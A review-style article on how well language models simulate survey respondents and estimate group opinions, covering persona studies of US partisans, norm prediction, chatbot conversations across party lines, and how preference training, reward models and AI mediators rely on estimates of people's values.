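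A newer model could portray each party less accurately without being less accurate for the whole sample. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash both had a median error of 7 points for the whole sample. But the median error rose from 12 points with the older model to 20 with the newer one for Democrats, and from 25 to 33 for Republicans.

Shor and colleagues also say that performance falls substantially for rarer groups, such as Black Republicans, but their figures for GPT-3.5 Turbo don't support that example. The average error was 27 points for Black Republicans, slightly smaller than for Republicans in general, and 21 points for Black Democrats, compared with 18 for all Democrats. Being a Republican seems to have affected the error more than belonging to a small group.

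Even the order of the details in the prompt changed the results. The researchers described the same 200 respondents to GPT-3.5 Turbo with their details in 100 different orders. Depending on the order, estimated support for limiting abortion to cases of rape, incest or danger to the mother's life ranged from 21% to 41%.

### What the newest models do

The problem persists in newer and larger models. Bang, Kim and Min (2026), in *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, tested three models from 2026, Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma-4-26B and OpenAI's GPT-6.1-Sol. The table shows the results for one US survey, in which 622 people answered 14 questions on climate, financial regulation, infrastructure, veterans' care and taxes. A value of 1 would mean a match with the real respondents.

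| Compared with real respondents | Qwen3.8-27B | Gemma-4-26B | GPT-6.1-Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap between the parties | 1.84 | 1.76 | 2.23 |
| Spread within a party | 0.91 | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Variation explained by party | 3.18 | 4.30 | 7.56 |
| Correlation between answers on different topics | 1.73 | 2.80 | 4.65 |

The last row measures how consistently a person's opinions follow one party's line, which averages can't show. Real people often combine a liberal view on climate with a conservative one on taxes, while the personas mostly kept to one party's positions. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that only people who follow politics closely tend to have such consistent opinions, so the models portrayed the public as more politically engaged than it is.

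GPT-6.1-Sol was the most extreme on all four measures, but the comparison isn't quite fair. It answered all of a persona's questions at once, at a low reasoning setting, which may have encouraged consistent answers. For the other two models, Gemma and Qwen, the researchers used the probabilities each model gave to the answer options. Still, size alone doesn't explain the differences between models, because Gemma's answers were more closely linked across topics than Qwen's on all three surveys, even though the two are similar in size.

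Bang and colleagues also tested how personas react to news stories. People who read a story framed around crime, terrorism, health care or the economy changed their views on related spending by 0.10 standard deviations on average, while Qwen's personas changed theirs by 0.64. The personas reacted most where people did, with a correlation of 0.85 between the two patterns of effects, but their reactions were exaggerated, as their party positions were.

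### A study in which the groups moved closer together

Kim and colleagues gave six models the profiles of 978 Americans who had answered 20 questions about climate change in December 2024. The models were GPT-5, GPT-4o and smaller versions of Llama 3, Mistral, Phi-4 and Gemma 3. Their answers had 28% less variance than people's, which fits the other studies. Unlike the other studies, though, this one found that the models tended to overstate concern among groups that cared less about the climate and understate it among groups that cared more, so the simulated groups were closer together than the real ones.

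The study averages over models with opposite errors, which may partly explain the result. Relative to moderates, Llama 3 overstated conservatives' concern by 7.5 points on a 100-point scale, while GPT-5 understated it by 2.7 points. The average also hides an exaggerated portrayal of very conservative people, whose concern the six models together understated by 7.7 points, again relative to moderates. A study's choice of models and groups can therefore affect whether it finds that models understate or exaggerate differences between groups.

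The models' personas also made women more concerned about the climate than men among White, Hispanic and Black people alike. The survey showed the same pattern for White and Hispanic people, but Black women were slightly less concerned than Black men. Comparing the answers only by gender, or only by race, would have missed this mismatch.

Kim and colleagues report even larger errors for very conservative Black men, with the models overstating how unconcerned they were by 19 points. That figure should be treated with caution because the group was probably very small. About 9% of the sample was very conservative and 11% was Black, so if strong conservatism were equally common in every racial group, only about ten respondents, men and women combined, would be both.

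### Making the members of a group less alike

Making personas' answers more random also makes them less consistent than real people's. Most of the respondents in Bang and colleagues' main survey answered the same questions again ten days later, and they moved to the other side of the scale in 8.1% of cases. When the researchers made Qwen's personas more varied by raising the temperature, adding life stories or telling the model that real people hold mixed views, the personas switched sides in 15% to 18% of cases. A company that surveyed these personas twice would mistake some of this randomness for changes of opinion.

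Real members of a party differ from each other in lasting ways, so the researchers gave each persona a level of interest in politics and a set of values. They also added statements such as that its views on taxes were somewhat more liberal than those of most people who share its politics. Personas with little interest in politics departed from the party line more often. These personas switched sides in 7.4% of cases. Among methods compared at nearly human levels of consistency, this one came closest to the real correlations between opinions on all three surveys, with both Qwen and Gemma.

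The method worked less well for GPT-6.1-Sol. It also relied on real survey results for each party to correct the averages, so researchers can't use it to learn where the parties stand. It can only suggest how opinions combine within them.

Telling a model what a particular person already thinks is one possible way to avoid stereotypes, but in one study it improved predictions barely more than giving the person's demographics. *What Helps Language Models Predict Human Beliefs* (Malone, Aiyappa and colleagues, 2025) tested how well nine small open models predicted which side users of a debating website would take. On an accuracy score out of 100, the models averaged 50.5 with no information about the user, 56.0 with demographics, 56.5 with the user's earlier opinions and 57.8 with both. Earlier opinions helped most on subjects such as cars and travel, and added little to demographics in politics.

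### Whether simulated partisans misjudge the other side

All these studies treat a persona's mistakes about a group as a failure. Kang, Moon and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Binding of Language Model Virtual Personas*, asked whether personas make the same mistakes as real members. Real Democrats overestimate how much Republicans dislike them, so a convincing simulated Democrat should too. A model that reproduces only an outsider's picture of Democrats might get their policy views right and still fail this test.

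The researchers repeated three earlier surveys of American partisans. The first measures a hostility gap, the difference between how a party's supporters and its opponents rate those supporters on traits such as morality and intelligence. The second measures a subversion gap, how much more willing people think the other party is to break democratic rules than that party's members think it is. The third measures a meta-perception gap, which is positive when people think the other side judges the parties more extremely than it actually does.

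They tested five base models: Mistral Small, Mixtral 8x22B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2-72B and Qwen2.5-72B. The simplest personas were short descriptions of a person's party, age, education and similar details. For richer ones, a base model answered open-ended interview questions about an invented life, and a second model rejected answers that contradicted earlier ones. Ten questions produced a backstory of about 2,100 words. The researchers then matched the backstories to the real participants by demographics. For comparison, they also built GPT-4o agents, in which simulated experts wrote notes on the backstory before the model reasoned about the persona's most likely answer.

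| Gap | Real people | Short descriptions | Interview backstories | GPT-4o agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hostility (Democrats, Republicans) | 1.63, 1.61 | 0.05 to 0.69 | 0.70 to 1.32 | 1.26, 1.49 |
| Subversion (Democrats, Republicans) | 0.445, 0.398 | 0.12 to 0.37 | 0.16 to 0.41 | 0.460, 0.499 |
| Meta-perception (Republicans only) | 1.18 | −1.51 to 4.50 | 1.01 to 2.72 | 0.41 |

In every model, personas with short descriptions understated hostility by more than half. Adding backstories reduced the error, but the personas still understated hostility. The GPT-4o agents look most accurate on the first two rows, and their subversion gap for Democrats is almost exactly right.

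However, the agents were far too uniform. For the subversion gap among Democrats, the effect size d was 3.6 for the agents and 1.9 for people. Since d is the gap divided by the spread, the spread must have been about 0.13 for the agents and 0.24 for people, so the agents varied about half as much. This might reflect GPT-4o's later training. But the researchers asked the agents for each persona's most likely answer, which would make any model's answers less varied.

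The base models often had the opposite problem. When Mistral Small received a persona's details as a list of questions and answers, the hostility gap was only 0.05, but the spread was about 1.0, compared with 0.74 among real people. The party label hardly affected the answers, which may be why these personas understated partisanship while the assistants in other studies exaggerated it. The questions also differed, since one set measured feelings about opponents and the other mostly views on policy.

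Partisans' beliefs about how the other party judges them were the hardest to simulate. Real partisans expected a harsher judgement than they received, but with short descriptions, Llama 3.1 70B reversed this gap for both parties. Qwen2.5-72B could make the gap almost four times too large for Republicans. The GPT-4o agents reversed it for Democrats (−0.17) and understated it for Republicans. With interview backstories, all five models got the direction right for Republicans, and four came within 0.2 points of the real gap. The results were weaker for Democrats, with a d of 0.14 for Llama 3.1 and 0.45 for Qwen2.5, against 0.76 among real people.

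Moon and colleagues used the same kind of backstory to test behaviour instead of opinions. In one experiment, people divided money between themselves and a stranger whose party they knew. In a 2014 version, real Democrats gave fellow Democrats 0.66 more than they gave Republicans, and Republicans favoured their own side by 0.65. Personas with short descriptions favoured their own side by 0.26 to 1.66 if they were Democrats, but by no more than 0.30 if they were Republicans. With backstories, the figures were 0.70 to 0.86 for Democrats and 0.58 to 0.73 for Republicans.

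The models' training data may have included some of these human studies, since they were published before the models were trained. Memory could therefore partly explain a good match. But it should have helped as much with the short descriptions as with the backstories, and it evidently didn't.

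## Whether language models estimate group views better than people do

A language model that imitates Republicans poorly may still contain good information about what they think. Researchers can test this by asking it what percentage of Republicans hold a view. Its estimate might repeat people's mistakes, or it might avoid them by drawing on the polls in its training text.

### Telling a shared error from a corrected one

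Separating these possibilities takes two questions to the model. How many people in a group hold a view, and how many do others believe hold it? Researchers then compare the answers with a survey of the group's opinions and a survey of people's guesses. In the 125-country climate survey, for example, 69% were willing to contribute and the average guess was 43%. We could interpret a model's answers like this:

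| Model's estimate of how many are willing | Model's estimate of what people guess | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 44% | The model shares the misperception |
| 68% | 44% | The model is right about opinion and about how people misjudge it |
| 68% | 66% | The model is right about opinion but misses the misperception |
| 85% | 80% | The model makes an error of its own |

Testing a model requires asking it both what people guess and what the true figure is. A model that correctly answers that people guess 44% could still estimate the true figure at 45% or 68%.

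We can also calculate how much of the human error a model repeats:

$$h = \frac{T - M}{T - G}$$

where $T$ is the true share, $G$ is people's average guess and $M$ is the model's estimate. If $h$ is 0, the model is right, and if $h$ is 1, it is exactly as wrong as people are. An estimate of 45% in the climate example gives an $h$ of 24/26, or 0.92.

The climate question alone can't show whether a model has learned people's mistakes, because a model that answered 50% to everything would score 0.73 on it. Questions on which people err away from 50% are more informative. For instance, US state politicians estimated support for giving working illegal immigrants legal status at 37%, when it was 46%. A cautious model would answer between 46% and 50%, so a model that answered 37% would probably have learned from the politicians' error or the same misleading evidence.

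None of the studies below performs the whole test on one set of questions, but each covers part of it.

### A direct contest on political opinions

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) asked both people and language models to estimate the percentage of a group that had chosen each answer to 100 contentious survey questions. The questions came from the Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, and the groups were Democrats, Republicans, men, women, Black people and White people. The people and models also estimated how likely Democrats, Republicans, men and women were to read each of 235 books.

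A guess's error is the share of respondents it puts on the wrong answer. If a group splits 60/40 and the guess is 80/20, the error is 20%. Guessers always knew which group they were judging, and in some cases they also saw the group's real answers to five similar questions.

| Guesser | Opinions, group only | Opinions, with examples | Books, group only | Books, with examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
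| GPT-4 | 18.1% | 17.9% | 24.8% | 20.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.8% | 14.6% | 28.5% | 20.7% |
| Llama 3 70B | 22.6% | 21.1% | 25.7% | 20.8% |
| People judging their own group | 29.7% | 28.3% | 28.1% | 23.6% |
| People judging another group | 32.2% | 27.8% | 27.3% | 23.7% |
| Same percentage for every answer | 38.1% | 38.1% | 22.3% | 22.3% |

On political and social opinions, GPT-4's error was about 40% smaller than people's when both knew only the group. Claude 3 Opus made much better use of examples than people did. On books, people did not beat a guess that gave every answer the same percentage, and these models beat it only when they had examples.

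Meister and colleagues conclude that models offer little improvement over people, who are known to be poor at this. That seems to understate the models' advantage on opinion questions. The overall errors, 20.4% for GPT-4 and 25.0% for people, include the book questions, where both did badly. The 25.0% may also understate how far off individual people were. The eight human figures in the table average 27.6%, so the researchers may have reached 25.0% by averaging several people's guesses before scoring them. If so, GPT-4 was more accurate than the combined guesses of a small group.

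How researchers get an answer from a model matters as much as which model they use. GPT-4's error on opinions was 18.1% when it stated percentages and 23.8% when it wrote out 30 individual answers. When the researchers used the probabilities that GPT-4 assigned to the answer letters, the error was 50.7%, far worse than people's. They found the same problem with a biased coin. When the prompt gave the exact odds, GPT-4 could state them correctly, but the probabilities it assigned to heads and tails were badly off. A study that relied on answer probabilities could therefore find that people estimate groups' views much better than GPT-4 does, even though GPT-4 is more accurate than people on the same questions when it states percentages.

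These scores measure the size of the errors but not their direction, so they can't show whether the models' remaining errors are the ones people make. In the questions about books, at least one stereotype appeared in both, since people and models both exaggerated Democrats' interest in reading, the models by more. When the models knew only the party, they estimated on average that 13% of Democrats would be "very unlikely" to read a given book and 25% would be "very likely" to, when the real figures were 33% and 12%.

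Pew publishes its results, so the models could have learned some of the answers in training. *Inferring the Public Mind* reduced this risk by testing GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on four recent Pew polls. GPT-4's error ranged from 4% to 9%. Both models' estimates were closer to Democrats' views than to Republicans', but this skew was weaker in later models. Asking for the public's overall view worked better than simulating individuals and averaging their answers, which fits the evidence that personas are too alike. The study doesn't appear to have asked people to make the same guesses. People made larger errors in other studies, around 20 points, but those studies asked different questions.

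All the models in Meister and colleagues' contest had also been trained to act as assistants. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Suh and colleagues, which found that such models were much worse at predicting opinions without examples than base models, which haven't had this training. Base models might therefore estimate group views better than the models in the contest did, but they are harder to test this way because they often don't follow an instruction to state percentages.

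### A contest that people couldn't win

Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues (2025) report a much more lopsided result in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms*. They combined 37 behaviours with 15 situations to make 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview or singing on a bus. There were also 555 participants, all from the United States, who each rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers asked GPT-4.5 to estimate the average rating for every scenario. Its mean absolute error was 0.68 points, and no participant's ratings were that close to the averages.

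However, the participants gave their own ratings rather than estimates of the average, and the researchers treated the distance from the average as an error. Someone might know that most Americans would give chewing gum on a bus a 7, but find it rude and give it a 4. That person would be 3 points off despite understanding the norm.

We can estimate the size of this handicap from the study's standard errors, which imply that individual ratings of a scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points. If the ratings were roughly normally distributed, a typical participant who knew every average exactly but gave their own ratings would miss the averages by about 1.6 points, more than twice GPT-4.5's error. Participants also had to answer in whole numbers while the model could use decimals, but this mattered little, since GPT-4.5 still beat 553 of the 555 participants when the researchers rounded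 its estimates.

Strimling and colleagues acknowledge the mismatch but defend the comparison by arguing that when people rate a behaviour's appropriateness, they are estimating a shared norm, not just stating a personal preference. This is plausible for some behaviours, since someone who enjoys belching in church presumably knows it's inappropriate.

But if people's ratings are estimates of what others accept, the average can contain an error that everyone shares. Suppose the men in Riyadh had rated how appropriate it is for a wife to work outside the home, based on what they thought other men accept. Their average would have been too low, and a model that matched it would have scored well for repeating their mistake. The study therefore can't show whether the model corrects human misperceptions, because either the participants weren't guessing what others accept, or the average used to score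 the model may include their shared error.

The result shows that models can learn a great deal about average judgements from text. Three later models were nearly as accurate, with mean absolute errors of 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.81 for GPT-5 and 0.87 for Claude Sonnet 4. Even with rounded estimates, each was more accurate than at least 96% of participants.

The models also made some of the same errors. All four rated kissing at the movies as more acceptable than people did, and mumbling there as less acceptable. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films and books over-represent romance in cinemas, and that "mumble" sounds negative even though it may be the politest way to talk during a film. Three of the four rated reading in church as far less acceptable than people did, perhaps because people thought of hymn books and prayer books.

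The correlations between the models' errors averaged 0.49 and ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. If the four models err by similar amounts, averaging their estimates would therefore reduce the typical error by only about a fifth. It would halve the error if their errors were independent. A developer who asks several models what the public thinks can't treat their agreement as strong confirmation, because they may all be making the same mistake.

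### Predicting what people wrongly believe

In *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action*, Powdthavee and Geiger (2026) asked four models to predict people's average guess in each of the 125 countries in the climate survey. Some prompts gave only the country's name. Others added the true share who were willing, and the fullest also included age, education, religion, income, inequality and temperature.

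| Average error, in percentage points | Country name only | Name and true support | All the information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.6 | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8.1 | 5.4 | 7.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | 9.0 | 13.8 | 13.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 13.0 | 14.9 | 14.8 |

With all the information, Claude's predictions had a correlation of 0.77 with people's real perception gaps, compared with only 0.15 for Gemini's. A 5-point error is small compared with the average gap of 29 points, counting each country equally. But the task may not require a sophisticated model, because an ordinary regression with the same information missed by 4.8 points. However, the regression also needed survey data on people's guesses from other countries, which the language models did not receive.

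Giving GPT-4o mini and Gemini the true level of support made them less accurate at predicting people's guesses. They relied on it too heavily and predicted guesses only 14 or 15 points below it. They therefore overestimated how well informed people are, which is nearly the opposite of sharing people's misperception.

Claude's good result doesn't show that it shares the misperception either. When the prompt includes the true figure, the model only has to predict how far people's guesses fall below it. Prompts that give only a country's name are a better test, but a model could do well on them in two ways. It could estimate support correctly and adjust for people's pessimism, or it could underestimate support as much as they do and report its own estimate. Powdthavee and Geiger could have distinguished these explanations by also asking the models how many people were actually willing, but they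 didn't.

Another possible explanation is that the models had memorized the survey's results, which came out in February 2024. According to their developers, Claude and Llama have training data from after that month and GPT-4o mini doesn't, which fits their ranking. But Gemini's data extend furthest, and it did worst. Swapping countries' names while keeping their other details also made almost no difference to the errors, which suggests that the models weren't simply recalling figures for each country.

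The predictions were worse for poorer countries and those with less internet access. Internet access accounted for 8% to 24% of the variation in a model's errors, depending on the model, and income per person accounted for 11% to 27%. Powdthavee and Geiger attribute this to the training data, which contain less text from these countries. This makes the method less accurate in poorer countries, where it would be most useful because surveys are harder to afford.

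The ranking also changed with the subject, so doing best on one misperception is a poor guide to doing best on another. On 24 questions about US climate policies, Llama's predictions differed from Americans' guesses by 3.7 points on average, Claude's by 8.3 and GPT-4o mini's by 17.0. Gemini gave no predictions.

These models described other people's mistakes. The simulated partisans in the study by Kang and colleagues had to make such mistakes themselves, and their mistakes were often too small or in the wrong direction. A model that can describe a misperception won't necessarily reproduce it when playing a character.

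### Errors that people and models may share

Some models predict harsher reactions from society than people do. In *Beyond Right and Wrong*, Rai, Kuang and colleagues (2026) asked 871 people how family and close friends, acquaintances, and strangers would react to everyday breaches of social rules, and how they should react. They put the same questions to six models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

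People expected strangers to do nothing in 60% of cases, compared with 22% for family and close friends. The models predicted too much punishment, especially gossip and verbal confrontation, and underestimated how often people leave strangers alone. Their predictions of whether someone would punish the rule-breaker also got worse with social distance. The average score, where 1 is perfect, fell from about 0.8 for family and close friends to 0.48 for strangers.

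This comparison measures the models against what people expect onlookers to do rather than what onlookers actually do. Rai and colleagues point out that people may already overestimate how much others punish, in which case the models exaggerate a human error. In the earlier formula, $h$ would then be greater than 1. Suppose strangers do nothing 75% of the time, people estimate 60% and a model estimates 45%. The model's error is 30 points and people's is 15, so $h$ is 2. But if strangers step in more often than people expect, the models could be closer to the truth than people are. Telling which is true would require observing real behaviour.

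Rai and colleagues suggest that people write more about moral outrage than about the many occasions when nobody reacted. That would be another case of unequal exposure. They also suggest that preference training may reward models for taking a clear moral stand. Their experiment doesn't separate these possible causes, since all six models had received preference training.

There is better evidence that models share people's error of expecting others to choose more rationally than they do. Liu, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are*, asked models to predict which of two gambles people would take. For example, a 50% chance of $11 pays more on average ($5.50) than a sure $5, but many people would take the $5. Across 9,831 such problems, people's choices correlated at 0.48 with the option that pays more on average, while GPT-4o's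 predictions of those choices correlated at 0.94 when it reasoned step by step. Its predictions came closer to people's real choices when the researchers asked it to predict what monkeys would do.

People also assume that others choose rationally when they interpret each other's choices. In a second experiment, the models saw what someone had chosen and inferred what that person liked. GPT-4o's inferences correlated at 0.97 with people's inferences about the same choices, and both were consistent with this assumption.

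This comes closer than any of the opinion studies to showing that people and models share a misperception, but no human participants predicted the gambles, so Liu and colleagues couldn't compare people's and models' errors on the same questions. Agreement between people and models about what someone likes also doesn't prove that they are mistaken, since a choice often does reveal a preference. And the models' errors may not come from people's beliefs about each other. Liu and colleagues suggest that editing removes mistakes and faulty logic from books and articles, so a model could overestimate how well people reason because it learned from carefully edited writing.

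### A chatbot as a guide to the other party

A model can correct someone's estimate of a group's views if its own estimate is closer to the truth, even if it is inaccurate. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 248 Democrats and 252 Republicans. Participants answered six questions about environmentally friendly consumption on a scale from 1 to 5, and estimated how a typical member of the other party would answer. The researchers also asked GPT-4o to answer the same questions as if it were a typical Republican or Democrat.

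| Party | Real average | Chatbot's average | Chatbot's error (d) | Other party's error (d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 3.73 | 3.08 | 0.61 | 1.49 |
| Democrats | 4.15 | 4.58 | 0.56 | 0.24 |

On this one subject, both chatbots, which used the same model, were too extreme. The gap between them was 1.49 points, about three and a half times the real gap of 0.42 between the parties. The Republican chatbot was still much closer to real Republicans than Democrats' guesses were, but the Democratic chatbot was further from real Democrats than Republicans' guesses were.

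The chatbots' positions are less certain than the table suggests, because the researchers calculated them from answer probabilities, the method that did badly in Meister and colleagues' comparison. GPT-4o might have given more accurate figures if they had asked it to estimate the average Republican's answers. In conversation, it might also have sounded either more or less extreme than its answer probabilities indicate.

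Each participant then talked for ten minutes with the chatbot from the other party and made the estimates again. Accuracy improved by 0.39 points on the five-point scale. The improvement was larger for Democrats (d = 0.71) than for Republicans (d = 0.22). This part of the research had no control group, so some of the improvement could come from answering the same questions twice or from guessing what the researchers wanted.

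Republicans improved even though the chatbot was further off than their average guess, probably because individual guesses can be much worse than the average, which is all the d of 0.24 describes. Suppose the true figure is 4.1 and two Republicans guess 3.0 and 4.8. Their average, 3.9, is only 0.2 too low, but their individual guesses are off by 1.1 and 0.7. If each moves halfway towards a chatbot's estimate of 4.6, they end up at 3.8 and 4.7, which are off by 0.3 and 0.6. An inaccurate chatbot can therefore help people who are far from the truth without improving the group's average, and it can make the average worse if everyone moves far enough.

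Conversations also made people feel warmer towards the other party, and the evidence for this is stronger because later experiments had control groups. In one, 679 Democrats either talked with a Republican chatbot, debated cats and dogs with a chatbot, or played Space Invaders. Those who had talked with the Republican chatbot rated Republicans at 29 out of 100 on average, compared with 17 in each of the other groups. In another, 67% of people who had talked with a chatbot from the other party chose a conversation with a real opponent over three minutes of contemplating their own death, compared with 61% of those who had not.

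Most of the increase in warmth didn't last. In an experiment with 1,104 Democrats, a five-minute chat raised their ratings of Republicans by nearly 10 points compared with a chat about cats and dogs. A week later the difference was 1 point, too small to distinguish from zero. An analysis of participants' rank order, which is better suited to the many ratings near zero, found that about a fifth of the effect remained. The follow-up measured only warmth, so we don't know whether more accurate beliefs last longer. Lira Luttges and colleagues suggest that repeated conversations might produce a lasting change, but they didn't test this.

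In the ten-minute study, people whose estimates became more accurate also tended to become warmer toward Republicans. This might mean accurate information reduces dislike, although experiments that corrected people's beliefs with survey figures had mixed results. People who enjoyed the conversation might also have both trusted the chatbot more and liked Republicans more.

A chatbot can make the parties seem closer without making people's beliefs about them more accurate. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), the researchers set which party a chatbot claimed to support and whether it agreed with the participant on an issue the participant had chosen. People who talked with an opponent that agreed with them saw a smaller gap between their own position and the other party's. But the researchers had told the chatbot to agree, regardless of how rare that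 view is among the party's real members. On an issue where the parties are far apart, such a conversation could lead someone who had judged the gap accurately to underestimate it.

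## Where AI systems depend on second-hand estimates of people's values

Developers who want an AI system to reflect people's values can ask people about them, but nobody can answer in advance for every situation the system will encounter. In the remaining situations, a person or a model has to estimate what people would have said. The table shows where this happens in eight kinds of system.

| System | What people say for themselves | What a person or model estimates |
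|---|---|---|
| Preference training with human raters | Which of two answers they prefer | How raters would judge answers they never saw |
| Preference training with an AI rater | Nothing at the rating stage | Every rating |
| Labels that predict other groups' reactions | Their own reactions | The other groups' reactions |
| Written principles | Which principles they support, if anyone asks | What the principles require in each case |
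| An AI mediator | Opinions, critiques and votes on drafts | Which drafts they would like to see |
| A set of statements representing a population | Opinions and a few ratings | Their ratings of every new statement |
| An AI delegate | Answers in an interview | Their opinion and vote on each topic |
| Simulated participants | Demographic details | Everything else |

### Preference training

A human rater in preference training compares answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers use many such choices to train a reward model, a program that can score any answer, and then train the language model to write answers that score well. The usual formula for the chance that a rater picks answer 1 over answer 2 is

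$$P(1 \succ 2) = \frac{e^{r_1}}{e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}}$$

where $r_1$ and $r_2$ are the two scores. If 70% of raters pick answer 1, training pushes the scores towards a difference of ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. The scores don't record who the other 30% were. They could be scattered across the population, or they could all belong to one religion.

The raters' instructions determine whether they give their own views or estimate other people's. A rater asked "Which answer do you prefer?" gives a first-order opinion, while one asked "Which answer would most users find more helpful?" gives a second-order belief, which can contain any of the errors people make about groups. Both questions produce the same record, that answer 1 beat answer 2, so a reward model's training data doesn't distinguish opinions from guesses about other people.

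*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) tested how closely seven openly available reward models match the opinions of 60 groups of Americans on 493 survey questions. Elle had each model score every possible answer to each question, converted the scores into percentages with a version of the formula above, and compared these with each group's answers. The models differed in how well they matched people overall, but the order of the groups from closest to furthest match tended to be similar across models (average correlation 0.67). The models came closest to people from the South and people with less formal education, and matched some religious groups and people with strong political views less closely.

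This may be weaker evidence about the models' opinions than it seems. If a reward model gives two answers similar scores, the percentages are near 50/50, which is only 5 points from a group that splits 55/45 but 40 points from one that splits 90/10. Groups whose members disagree a lot would then appear well represented whichever answer the model favoured. People with strong political views probably disagree with each other less, so they would appear less well represented. The percentages also depend on the scale of the scores. A difference of 0.4 between two scores gives 60/40, and multiplying every score by ten changes that to 98/2, although the model still prefers the same answer.

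Elle also tried telling the reward models which group to represent. The effects were small (0.06 to 0.15), and most models matched the groups better without the instruction. A developer therefore can't assume that a reward model trained on one set of raters will reflect another group's views when instructed to. Most of the data come from 2024, so newer reward models may respond differently.

Developers can also have a language model do the rating. People's values then enter only through the text and ratings used to train the model and the written instructions it receives. A single AI rater can make the same mistake in every comparison, and adding other models helps only partly because different models tend to share errors. An AI rater could still estimate people's views better than a human rater would, since GPT-4 estimated US groups' survey answers more accurately than people did. That advantage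 matters only when the task is to estimate someone else's view. A developer who wants to know what human raters themselves prefer could ask them instead of relying on a model's estimate.

### Asking raters to speak for their opponents

In some rating tasks, raters explicitly guess another group's views. For *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023) collected 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned guns and 600 abortion. About 750 Democrats, Republicans and Independents said how offensive they found the comments and how offensive they thought supporters of the other parties would find them. Around 20 people judged each comment, with at least six from each political group.

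The researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for the agreement expected by chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{observed agreement} - \text{chance agreement}}{1 - \text{chance agreement}}$$

Even when people gave their own views, the groups often disagreed. The highest kappa between any two groups was 0.43, for Democrats and Independents. If each group had called half of the comments offensive, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 72% of them, compared with 50% by chance.

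Republicans were the worst at predicting what other groups would find offensive, and Democrats and Independents were also bad at predicting what Republicans would find offensive. Democrats and Independents predicted each other reasonably well, but they agreed most in their predictions about Republicans, which were often wrong. Developers often treat agreement between raters as a sign of good data. If a team of Democrats and Independents had labelled comments on Republicans' behalf, their labels would have passed that test even though they shared a mistaken idea of Republicans.

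Small panels explain some of the low accuracy. If 60% of all Republicans would find a comment offensive, there is a 29% chance that most of a seven-person panel would vote that it isn't, and someone who predicted Republicans correctly would count as wrong. Panel size doesn't explain why Democrats and Independents agreed with each other more than with Republicans, since their panels were about as small as the Republican ones.

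Weerasooriya and colleagues also told GPT-3.5 to play a supporter of one party and judge how offensive supporters of another would find a comment. Its judgements agreed more with those of older automatic filters than with people's. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, so this is weak evidence about current models, but using it did not solve the raters' problem at the time.

### Written principles

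The public can also help write the rules a model follows. In 2023 Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to propose principles for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. Participants used Polis, an online platform that shows where groups of voters agree and differ. Anthropic then trained a model on the resulting principles.

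When people vote on principles for an AI system, they express their own views, but only in general terms. Someone who votes for "treat all religions fairly" hasn't said whether a chatbot should help a parent write to a school asking to excuse a child from biology lessons. Two people who voted for the principle could disagree about the letter. A model applying the principle to this request therefore has to guess at the voters' values.

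Anthropic's more recent approach leaves more to the model's judgement. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) wrote *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses in training. Several Claude models and outside reviewers contributed to it. Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* explains that the earlier version was a list of standalone principles. The new one gives reasons, because the company wants its models to use good judgement in situations nobody foresaw.

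The constitution sets out the developer's view of how a model should behave, not the result of a public vote. But a model that uses judgement on a disputed subject still has to estimate what people on each side would consider fair. If it followed a strict rule, whoever wrote the rule would have had to make that estimate instead.

### A mediator that predicts votes

The Habermas Machine, named after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, helps small groups write a statement that expresses their common ground. Researchers at Google DeepMind introduced it in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (2024), a study with 5,734 participants. It works as follows:

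1. Up to five people each write a short opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
2. A language model drafts a set of possible group statements, for example 32.
3. A second model reads each person's opinion and predicts how that person would rank the drafts.
4. The system combines the predicted rankings as if they were votes, and shows the group one or more of the winners.
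5. The participants rank the statements they see and write critiques of the one that comes top.
6. The system uses the critiques to produce revised statements. The participants rank these too, and finally choose between the first winner and the revised one.

The system counts votes with the Schulze method, which compares the drafts in pairs. Suppose seven people prefer draft A to B by 5 votes to 2, B to C by 5 to 2, and C to A by 4 to 3. Every draft loses to another, so the method compares chains of victories, scoring each chain by the lowest winning vote count in it. The chain from A through B to C scores 5, while C's direct victory over A scores 4, so A wins.

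Participants in the Habermas Machine write opinions, rank statements and write critiques themselves. Between these steps, a model predicts their votes on draft statements. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) draws the same distinction, noting that the system infers people's support for statements instead of asking for it directly. Participants' own rankings provide a check, because people can reject a statement that misrepresents them. But they can't choose a draft that lost the predicted election, because they never see it.

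Correct predictions wouldn't fully solve this problem, because the best statement for some participants might not be among the drafts. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) therefore looks for a voting rule that guarantees minorities some influence in every deliberation, even though the number of possible statements is practically unlimited.

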